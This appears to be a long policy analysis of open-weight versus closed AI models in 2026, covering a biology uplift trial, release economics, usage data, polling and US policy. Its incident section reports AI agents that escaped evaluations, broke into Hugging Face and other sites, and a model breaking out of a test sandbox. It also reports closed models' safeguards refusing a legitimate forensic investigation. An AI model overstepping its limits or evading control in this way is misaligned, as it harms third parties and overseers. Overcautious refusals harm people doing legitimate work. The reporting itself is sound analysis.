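### A trial with laboratory beginners

Biology has no comparable record of misuse, so the best evidence comes from an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A virus used as a research tool stood in for a dangerous one.

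All the volunteers could search the web, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people with models than without. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

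One difficulty was that the models often proposed the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and beginners could not tell. People in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. By the end, people with access to models had come to think less of them, and people without access had become more confident that models would have helped. Although the models scored highly on written biology tests, they evidently gave beginners little practical help.

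But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect in 2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

All the models in the trial were closed, but with the classifiers off they resembled open-weight models of the same ability. One of them, GPT-5, was added partway through, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 matched it on Epoch's general index in April 2026. If the two are also similarly capable in biology, the trial suggests that publishing a model of that level added only modestly to what an untrained person could do alone.

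The trial cannot show the same for the models of late 2026. One of the main obstacles the volunteers met was that models proposed the wrong sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology already make fewer of these errors. The trial also did not cover trained biologists, who can recognise a bad suggestion and ask a better question. On the other hand, a real attempt would have been harder than the trial, because the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the steps into one continuous process. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, which is what worries Amodei.

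### Closed models that attacked other companies

In the best-known AI attack of July 2026, the attacking side used no open-weight models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into the company. The agents got in through a malicious dataset, took credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents ran on. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had occurred during an evaluation of its own models. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic also disclosed incidents that summer in which its models evaded security controls and attacked third-party websites.

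The letter's signatories are right that closed models are not inherently safe. A closed developer's filters and account bans are meant to restrain customers, and they are little help if the model escapes the developer's own tests.

The same incidents give no reason to think open release would have been safer. A developer has to test an open model before publishing it and can make the same mistakes. After publication, thousands of other people can run it as an agent, some with much less care. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. In October, The Straits Times had reported no evidence that agents built on Chinese models had escaped their operators' control. American companies may have had more accidents because they were testing more capable models, or may have been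 better able to notice and report accidents.

Closed weights also made the aftermath easier to handle. OpenAI could identify the agents as its own and bring in outside researchers to review their behaviour. Artzi argues that when a model hacks into your system, it helps to have a liable party to turn to, as Hugging Face had. If the agents had run on a downloaded model on rented servers, Hugging Face might never have learned who was responsible.

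### Defenders who needed an open model

Hugging Face's investigation is the best evidence that open weights help defenders. Its staff wanted AI to help them reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, which Brookings identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked these because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log on those servers.

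Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) noted that this part of the disclosure received even more attention than the attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised security teams to test hosted models on real attack material before an emergency and to keep an open-weight model ready. Hugging Face gave similar advice, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

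Benefits, like harms, should be judged by what open weights add beyond the alternatives. Without GLM-5.2, the staff would probably have worked more slowly, or asked a closed provider to relax its safeguards for them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows that giving selected defenders a closed model can also work on a large scale. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for special access, may not qualify if it is small, and may be unwilling to send stolen passwords to another firm.

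GLM-5.2 was good enough, although it was also several months behind the best closed models. This supports keeping capable open models available to defenders more than it supports publishing each new advance immediately. It is a single case, from a company that hosts open models and signed the July letter. There are still few well-documented examples of defenders who could not have managed without open weights, so the letter's general claim rests more on argument than on such examples.

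### What an uneventful record is worth

Nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to an open-weight model. This offers little reassurance about models with dangerous abilities, because most of the record comes from models that could not have caused a catastrophe. GLM-5.3, the first open model to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits, had been public for only about three months by early December 2026. If such models caused catastrophes at random, averaging one a year, the chance of seeing none in the first three months would be e^(−0.25), or 78%. Someone who initially thought the models were equally likely to be harmless or this dangerous would now put the chance that they were harmless at only 56%.

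Misuse short of a catastrophe is harder to detect with open models than with closed ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on what Google learns from Gemini, and other closed developers can search their own logs. Nobody has such logs for a model running on a criminal's computer. If criminals misused open and closed models 100 times each, and investigators detected 30% of the closed cases and 3% of the open ones, the published record would show ten times as much misuse of closed models as of open ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models for harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards, but the number of such models does not show how people used them.

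Investigators may discover misuse without learning that a model was involved. Check Point Research at first thought a coordinated team had made VoidLink, and learned that one person had built it with AI only because the developer left his files exposed. It expects the most skilled criminals to leave the fewest traces. The Internet Watch Foundation says it cannot see a substantial share of AI-generated abuse material because it is on offline devices and in encrypted networks. Everyone would notice a pandemic, but investigators might never establish whether someone had used a model to create it. Failed attempts would be the most useful warning, but they might never be discovered.

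Missing evidence doesn't show that harm occurred either, and investigators can recover some of it, as the FBI did by examining the attackers' own copies of ARTEX. But the letter's signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". With an open model, harm may be demonstrated only after people have copies that nobody can recall, or not at all.

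## Who releases near-frontier models and who pays for them

People who argue over misuse assume that someone will keep training powerful models and giving them away. Companies mostly do this for commercial reasons, which can change. Their behaviour in 2026 is evidence of how secure the supply of near-frontier weights would be without government interference.

### The releases of 2026

Chinese companies published most of the leading open models of 2026. The table gives the main releases and the terms that came with them.

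| Developer | Country | Model | Date of weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Free to download, adapt and run on a company's own servers |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 | Late July 2026 | Moonshot's own licence, stricter than the one for K2 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8-Max | Summer 2026 | Apache for the version with 27 billion parameters, commercial limits on the one with 2.4 trillion |
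| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | About the end of August 2026 | Security partners first, then public |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | By September 2026 | Public weights that other companies can host |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6 | September 2026 | Public weights |
| Meituan | China | LongCat-2.5 | 9 November 2026 | MIT |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron | 2026 | Public weights; 19 Nvidia models use the OpenMDW-1.1 licence |
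| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling | 2026 | Public weights |
| Meta | United States | Muse Glimmer (a small model) | Announced 10 August 2026, weights still pending in early September | Apache |

The MIT and Apache licences come from ordinary software and allow almost any use, including commercial use. Meituan, a food-delivery and e-commerce company, published the weights of LongCat-2.5 a week after introducing the model (Franzen, 2026, *Meituan releases the open weights of its LongCat-2.5 LLM with vision*). SiliconANGLE reported Xiaomi's release in September. The largest models tend to carry more conditions, as RedMonk found with Kimi K3 and the bigger Qwen. Courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, so some of these conditions may be hard to enforce.

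*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) named four capable open models in late September, all of them Chinese: GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8. RedMonk counts Inkling and Nemotron as rare exceptions among the largest and best open models. The newspaper Dawn describes France's Mistral as largely alone among Western companies in championing open models, but RedMonk does not list it with those exceptions. In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert expected the start-up Reflection AI to challenge the Chinese companies with a large model in 2026. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), published in late November, gave Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines as examples of American publishers of open models and did not mention Reflection.

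Users may hardly notice how far these models lag behind the best. On the website Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In the week to 22 November, the highest-placed Chinese model was Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1,488 points, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527. By the usual formula for such scores, voters would prefer Gemini's answer about 56% of the time. Arena measures only which answers people prefer, and tests of hacking or long tasks show larger gaps, but for everyday questions a customer could reasonably choose the cheaper model.

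### Why companies give models away

Downloads bring in no money, so developers have to profit from something else. In August 2025, the Hindustan Times article *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* compared open developers with Google, which gives away the Android operating system and earns money from search and YouTube.

Nvidia has the simplest motive, because open models spread demand for its chips beyond a handful of leading developers, as The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* explains. Chips and models are complements, meaning that people use them together, so a company that sells one gains when the other becomes cheap and may even pay to make it free. Alibaba has a similar reason to publish Qwen, since people who adopt it may rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Alibaba's revenue from AI products reached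 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*. IBM publishes its small Granite models and sells consulting and software to the companies that use them.

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no such older business. They release their models to win customers, some of whom would never send their data to an unfamiliar Chinese company but will run its model on their own machines. Other customers find it easier to pay the developer to host the model. DeepSeek had so much demand by mid-November that it capped free users and reserved computing power for paying ones, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. Wide use also helps improve a model, which then attracts more users, a cycle Luong (2026) describes in *Two Loops*.

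Governments support open models to raise their national standing. RedMonk reports that China helps subsidise its open developers, partly through an $8 billion investment fund. The United Arab Emirates and Switzerland support smaller efforts. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a conversation with the policy writer Dean Ball, Lambert reasons that a country gains no real power from a second-rate closed model. He therefore expects countries in that position to release their models openly.

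### Companies that changed their minds

Meta, which could fund Llama from its advertising income, began taking longer to release weights before it stopped releasing those of its flagship model. It published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but published Llama 3.1's 96 days after the announcement, by RedMonk's count. It called Muse Spark "not suitable for open sourcing" and later released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from it. By late November, Meta's Muse Wonder ranked fourth on Arena's list and was priced at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Meta now has a frontier model that people will pay for, which it lacked when Llama 4 disappointed.

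OpenAI releases open weights only for models less capable than its best. It published gpt-oss while Chinese open models were putting pressure on American companies, but kept GPT-5 closed. Lambert thinks gpt-oss had a "horrible launch" because it was hard to use, yet it later became one of the most popular models ever. OpenAI therefore got many of the benefits of openness without releasing its best model. Lambert expects Google, Thinking Machines and a smaller company, Arcee AI, to also publish many strong models that customers can adapt, but none at the frontier.

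Some companies have become more open. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that Baidu began releasing weights after pursuing a closed strategy. Alibaba first kept Qwen 3.8-Max closed, then released the weights but limited commercial use of the largest version. Moonshot, by contrast, tightened its licence between K2 and K3.

Most of these changes fit a pattern in which companies that are behind release open weights to attract users, and companies whose models are good enough to sell close them or add conditions. Alibaba fits only partly. If the pattern holds, developers become less likely to release openly as they succeed, because a developer that reaches the frontier has the most to gain by charging for its model.

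Delays between announcing a model and publishing its weights are an early sign of such a change. Developers once waited mainly for safety reviews, but RedMonk thinks the motive is now more often commercial. American companies frequently take 100 days or more, if they publish at all, while Chinese companies typically take 10 to 14 days. Meituan took one week in November, which doesn't suggest that Chinese delays are growing.

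### How much people use open models

OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models, publishes the most-quoted figures on use. According to Uren, 60% of the tokens its American users requested in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open models rose from 4.5% of business use on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026. According to OhmyNews, seven of the ten most-used models were Chinese by the third week of November and produced 89% of the top ten's tokens, with DeepSeek alone producing more than half.

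Dawn links the growing interest in open models to the American government's June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models. People who had built products on Claude Fable 5 suddenly lost access to it. But the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June, so the restrictions can explain only the last part of the decline, and price probably mattered more.

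OpenRouter's figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, as House investigators warned, because they don't include models that companies download and run on their own servers. They may also overstate it, because OpenRouter's customers are the ones most likely to shop around, and the figures leave out people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

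Token share is also a poor measure of spending. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If every closed model cost 30 times as much as every open one, open models' 60% share of tokens would account for about 5% of spending. If closed models cost three times as much, it would account for a third. The price gap is sometimes much smaller. On Arena's list, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro cost the same as Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first.

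Download figures include people who run models privately, but a download does not show whether anyone used the model. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an account of the House investigation. Adapting a model suggests more active use than downloading it. According to Luong, developers had built over 100,000 models on Qwen by March 2026. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* puts the number above 113,000, more than the total built on Meta's and Google's models combined.

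### Three American customers

The best evidence about individual companies comes from a 20 November report by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026). They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. The committees wanted to show a danger, and they called the three companies illustrative, so the cases are weak evidence of how common such use is. But the details come from the companies' own documents and briefings.

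Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but this became public only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model. DoorDash put 25 Chinese model families to "non-trivial" use, meaning that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

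According to Bot Mutiny, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid any Chinese developer for a model, and neither has a standing contract with one. They pay for computers and engineers, but none of that money need reach the people who trained the models. (A company that rents the model from its developer does pay, as many DeepSeek customers do.)

These customers can also leave. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. Cursor plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Its owner, SpaceX, develops the rival Grok models, so Cursor may also have other reasons. Oversea-Chinese Banking in Singapore uses Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek in about 30 internal tools and avoids depending on any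 one of them.

The committees fear that American companies will become dependent on Chinese models and then face higher prices. Judging by the DoorDash figures, that dependence is limited so far. This is reassuring for customers but bad for developers, who hoped free weights would tie people to their paid services.

### Why open models are short of money

Suppose a new model would be worth $10 billion in total to its users and would cost $500 million to train. Its developer would earn $1 billion from hosting and related sales if it published the weights, or $3 billion if it kept the model closed. The profit would be $500 million from publishing and $2.5 billion from staying closed. A company with nothing else to sell therefore has a strong reason to stay closed, even though publishing would be profitable.

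Two kinds of company might still publish: a chipmaker such as Nvidia, which might sell more than $3 billion of extra chips to the model's users, and a little-known laboratory, which might earn less than $1 billion from a closed service because few customers would trust it with their data. These are roughly the companies that do publish large models, though the laboratory would lose this reason to publish once it became well known.

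If training costs rose to $2 billion, a developer that published its model would lose $1 billion. The model would still be worth five times its cost to users, but nobody who expected to publish it would have a commercial reason to train it. Each user would like the model to exist but would prefer somebody else to pay, so open models are underfunded even where they are legal.

The developer could still cover its costs if the model's value grew as fast as the cost of training. At the same rate of recovery, a model that cost $2 billion to train would have to be worth at least $20 billion to its users. But a more valuable model would also earn more as a closed service, which would give the developer more reason not to release it. Lambert likewise argues that better models will increase the profit from selling them but not from giving them away.

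He applies it to companies that publish models because they sell a complement. They could afford this when a model cost a hundred million dollars, but he points out that nobody has ever given away a complement that cost a trillion dollars to make. He expects the pressure to reach Chinese start-ups first, and thinks Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax will show signs of financial trouble in the coming years if they keep their current strategy.

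Investors are covering the difference for now. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan, and OhmyNews reports that it raised about 100 billion more in October. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reports that the October round raised at least $12 billion, with backing from the Chinese technology company Tencent. The largest share will reportedly go into DeepSeek's own data centres. The funding is therefore largely for building a hosting business, and investors may eventually ask why DeepSeek lets competitors host the same model more cheaply. The House committees report that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

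### Lambert's consortium

Lambert thinks the only stable long-term way to fund near-frontier open models is a consortium of companies that share the cost. He expects demand to grow as more businesses rely on open models and fewer can afford to train one. Demand would grow further if developers stopped selling access to their best closed models. A company that cannot spend billions of dollars might pay a tenth of the cost, or a fiftieth if enough others joined. In return, it could influence choices such as the model's size, or get early access to prepare its own tools.

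Members would still be tempted to let others pay. Suppose fifty companies each contribute $40 million to a $2 billion model that is worth $100 million to each. Each member gains $60 million, but a company that stays out gains $100 million because the weights are public. Any member that thinks the project would go ahead without its money therefore does better to leave, unless early access and influence are worth at least $40 million to it. The founders could agree to start only if all fifty pay, but then any one company could stop the project.

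Lambert's own doubts are about engineering. His instinct is that a consortium will fail, because training a model takes great concentration and close coordination of every part of the work. The people doing it need to follow their own vision, but a consortium has to serve everyone who pays. He praises the Swiss effort but says it suffers from staff turnover and "consortium life". He still thinks the need for open models will eventually force companies to try.

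Ball suggests that sovereign wealth funds and pension funds could contribute too. He sees open models as insurance against government control of AI, and says foreign officials already fear that an American president could switch off the closed models their public services use. Insurance might be easier to sell than a better chatbot, because a buyer can value it even if the open model is somewhat worse than closed ones. Still, Ball doubts that a global consortium would be good for the world, and he is pessimistic about open models over the next five years.

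The nearest thing to a consortium so far is the Nemotron Coalition, which Lambert describes as Nvidia's attempt to start one with its own money. Nvidia avoids much of the problem of shared payment because it can recover its costs through chip sales. But the project then depends on one company. Lambert gives three reasons why Nvidia might withdraw:

- Nemotron could compete too successfully with Nvidia's biggest customers.
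- Those customers could start making their own chips, which would cut the profits that pay for it.
- Nvidia could do so well that it kept its chips and its best models for itself.

Nvidia's management could also change its mind. Jensen Huang, its chief executive and the most prominent American advocate of open weights, resigned in November over reports about his private life, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. A coalition with several large funders would have been less vulnerable to his departure.

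Governments could also fund open models. The House committees want the government to give American open developers computing power and to buy their models. That could close part of the gap, but nobody knows whether a government would keep paying as costs rise.

### Money or law

Financial pressure is a more immediate threat to American open models than regulation, because it has already changed what companies publish. Meta and OpenAI closed their best models though no law required it, and the American companies that still publish mostly release small ones. Meanwhile, The Straits Times reports that the White House affirmed its "strong support" for open weights on 24 November and had earlier exempted them from voluntary safety tests. The rules under discussion would mainly affect who uses Chinese models, not who may publish open ones.

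The answer is less clear for Chinese models. Lambert's forecast of financial trouble may be right, but DeepSeek's fundraising makes its own sudden collapse in 2027 unlikely. Financial pressure would probably lead gradually to stricter licences, longer delays and smaller open models. The Chinese government could end the supply much faster, and the House committees cite reports that it has considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced models.

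American limits on Chinese models would reduce their developers' funding less than one might expect. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the developers nothing, so the developers would lose little if the two companies had to stop using the models. They would lose more if American customers had to stop paying for hosted models, and they would also lose the chance to charge large companies later.

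## Public opinion and political pressure in the United States

American politicians who want to limit open models can point to public worry about AI. In 2026 most people told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, and large majorities wanted someone to check powerful models before release. But pollsters rarely asked about open weights, and none of the findings below covers whether people should be able to download a model. Officials discussed several restrictions on open models that year but had adopted none by early December.

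### What pollsters asked

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June. Respondents came from panels that people volunteer to join, and the institute weighted their answers by age, education, past vote and other traits. In many questions, they had to choose between two policies, each described in a few sentences.

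| Choice offered | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety measures, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety measures, or a temporary ban on stronger AI | 66% | 21% |
| Temporary ban on stronger AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review before release, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |

The ban in these questions would have stopped anyone from building systems more powerful than any in existence until research showed them to be safe. Support for it was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. Support for banning open release would probably depend just as much on the alternative offered. A majority might choose a ban over no rules, but most of them might drop it if testing were an option.

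Some of the answers would rule out open release near the frontier if a government took them literally. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", but nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded. On another question, 64% supported restricting the sharing of AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and publishing weights shares them with everyone. But neither question mentioned open models. Respondents read a case against export restrictions that covered American competitiveness and other countries building their own industries, but not the possibility that such rules might end the supply of free models to American companies.

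In a July poll of 1,690 people, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, and 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky one, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). A government could use that authority to stop a developer from publishing weights or to block a closed chatbot, though most respondents probably had chatbots in mind.

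Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but more want to slow it than to pause it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that, to allow time for safety assessments, 47% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to slow the development of powerful AI and 30% wanted to pause it. Another 14% wanted to keep the current pace, and 5% wanted to go faster.

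### Safety against competition with China

Fear of falling behind China complicates these answers. Quinnipiac found that 81% thought safety should come before staying ahead in the innovation race, but 69% also thought it was important to keep competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, also found that more people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, yet most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

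Support for caution weakens when a poll question mentions the trade-off. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise keeping the lead. In the survey by the Associated Press and NORC, where respondents were asked about each goal separately, about eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

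It is unclear from these polls whether the public would support limits on open weights. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so a respondent who worries about China might want to keep those models out of the United States, or might want American companies to publish better ones. The poll results are consistent with either preference.

The wording of a question can also change how worried people appear. In March, Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reported a survey by the non-profit Fathom in which 40% were excited about AI, 23% were concerned and 35% felt both. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 18% were more excited and 56% more concerned. Fathom let people choose both, while the institute asked which feeling was stronger and offered a neutral answer. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between the two surveys, so some of the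 difference may be a real change in opinion.

Better information would not necessarily make people favour openness. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that people who scored well on a test of AI knowledge wanted heavier regulation than those who scored badly. People who said they had experience with AI were more willing to involve the companies. Still, the public doesn't trust the industry much. In Verasight's figures, 43% thought rules drafted by industry mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protect the public. That distrust could hurt open models as easily as closed ones, since large companies promote both.

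The polls show most clearly that Americans want independent tests before AI models are released and are willing to let the government act on the results. They have not asked for a ban on downloads. But letting the government block releases based on those tests would affect open developers most, because they cannot tighten a model's safeguards after releasing it.

### The June curbs and a forecast of a ban

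The government's first formal response in 2026 was much milder than voters preferred. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to let the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the order stressed that participation was voluntary and warned against "overly burdensome regulation".

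Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill closer to the public's preference. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year. They would have to publish a safety plan, hire independent auditors every six months and disclose their risk assessments before each release, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. The revenue threshold would exempt an open-weight start-up with little income, however capable its model, but the bill would cover Nvidia or Meta if either published a powerful enough model.

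In June, the government went well beyond its voluntary order and forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, citing security concerns. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters his company had worked "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol later that month. These events showed that officials were prepared to act without waiting for Congress, though none of them affected open models.

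Nathan Lambert took these events as a warning, writing on 12 July 2026 that the government's most likely next step was to ban or indefinitely delay any open model clearly stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected this within six months, reasoning that an open model would soon match Mythos and that the government's new tests would flag it. He thought that once officials had a right to review open models, they would approve them more slowly than closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and their owners lobby far more effectively. He had also heard that the White House was discussing an executive order on open models, though he had no official information. He guessed that the order might at first cover only Chinese models and only government use.

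Lambert thought open models lacked a powerful advocate in business. Their developers had been trying to make their case, and he quoted a report that a Reflection AI representative at a White House meeting on 9 June had asked for exemptions based on what an open model could do. But Reflection had not yet released a model. Lambert urged companies outside the frontier laboratories to form a coalition, and American companies to publish an open model good enough to end the impression that only China made them.

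### Kimi K3 and the July letter

Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared that month and seemed to confirm his fears. Forlini reports that the administration, with a small group of advisers, considered banning Chinese open models, hoping to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead. It also considered sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distilling American models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that officials preferred to ban specific models on national security grounds. If those were the strongest models, the ban could have had an effect similar to the one Lambert predicted.

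Jensen Huang of Nvidia published the open letter against restrictions on 24 July, in his first post on X. About two dozen companies and groups had signed it, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Microsoft then posted a copy with a longer list of signatories. Google and OpenAI at first abstained but signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the data company Palantir and the programming start-up Replit also signed.

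The letter made an argument about national power as well as claims about safety. The copy that Microsoft (2026) posted compares open models with open-source software, which the American military and the largest technology companies came to depend on. It argues that the world will judge American leadership by whether open technology spreads through every part of the economy, not by one frontier model. A politician could accept that argument without having an opinion on whether open weights help defenders.

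Forlini doubted that principle explained which companies were on the list. Nvidia wants more customers for its chips. Replit builds products on other companies' models and wants them cheap, and its president, Michele Catasta, told her that Chinese models could bring welcome "price pressure". OpenAI may have wanted to discourage the government from deciding which models companies can offer, because it had just been through that itself. According to The New York Times, OpenAI and Anthropic were both lobbying privately to restrict Chinese open models, which would make OpenAI's place on the list harder to explain.

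Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July Dario Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation. By the end of July, critics including David Sacks, an influential AI adviser to the White House, had accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic was then the best-known American company asking for tests of open models, and it had an obvious commercial reason to want them.

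### The August exemption

On 4 August White House officials explained their testing framework to staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The framework would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The officials did not publish the framework, so every account of it comes from people who spoke anonymously.

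Those accounts seem to disagree about Chinese models, but the exemption covers open models from any country. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story, cites sources who said officials had told the companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be subject to the tests. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the guidelines exempted open models "made by U.S. companies", which might suggest that Chinese ones had to be tested, but he also reported that the framework covered only closed American models with leading hacking ability.

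The exemption is also narrow. The tests are voluntary, so it means only that the government won't ask for an open model before its release. American officials can download the model afterwards like anyone else, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency based on American coverage, notes that open models might still have to undergo review later if they achieved a breakthrough in capability.

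Critics find it odd to exempt open models from testing, since they are the only models that nobody can recall. They argue that a test before publication matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because it is the last chance to act on the result. The exemption was a setback for Amodei, who had asked for mandatory tests of both open and closed models a week earlier. Simon Hedlin made a related complaint in September, when Trump was about to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping. He thought American policy on increasingly capable open models had received surprisingly little attention, and he wanted the government to make safer American ones a national priority.

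Five Democratic senators objected on grounds of fairness in a letter to Trump the same day. The letter, quoted in The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*, criticized "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American systems while Chinese alternatives looked cheaper and more predictable. The senators wanted Congress to make tests permanent for the most advanced American-made models. That would not cover Kimi K3, but their complaint also applies to the exemption for open-weight models, which now gives companies that want to avoid delays a reason to choose a model the government has not examined.

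Defenders reply that a formal process would harm the industry and quickly become useless. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said at a conference that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and be obsolete within 48 hours. He also said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" to play and that the administration wanted to support American versions. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that open models are not inherently more dangerous than closed ones of equal ability and that restricting them poses the greater risk, to innovation and liberty. (It supports this partly with the Hugging Face attack, which it wrongly attributes to Claude.)

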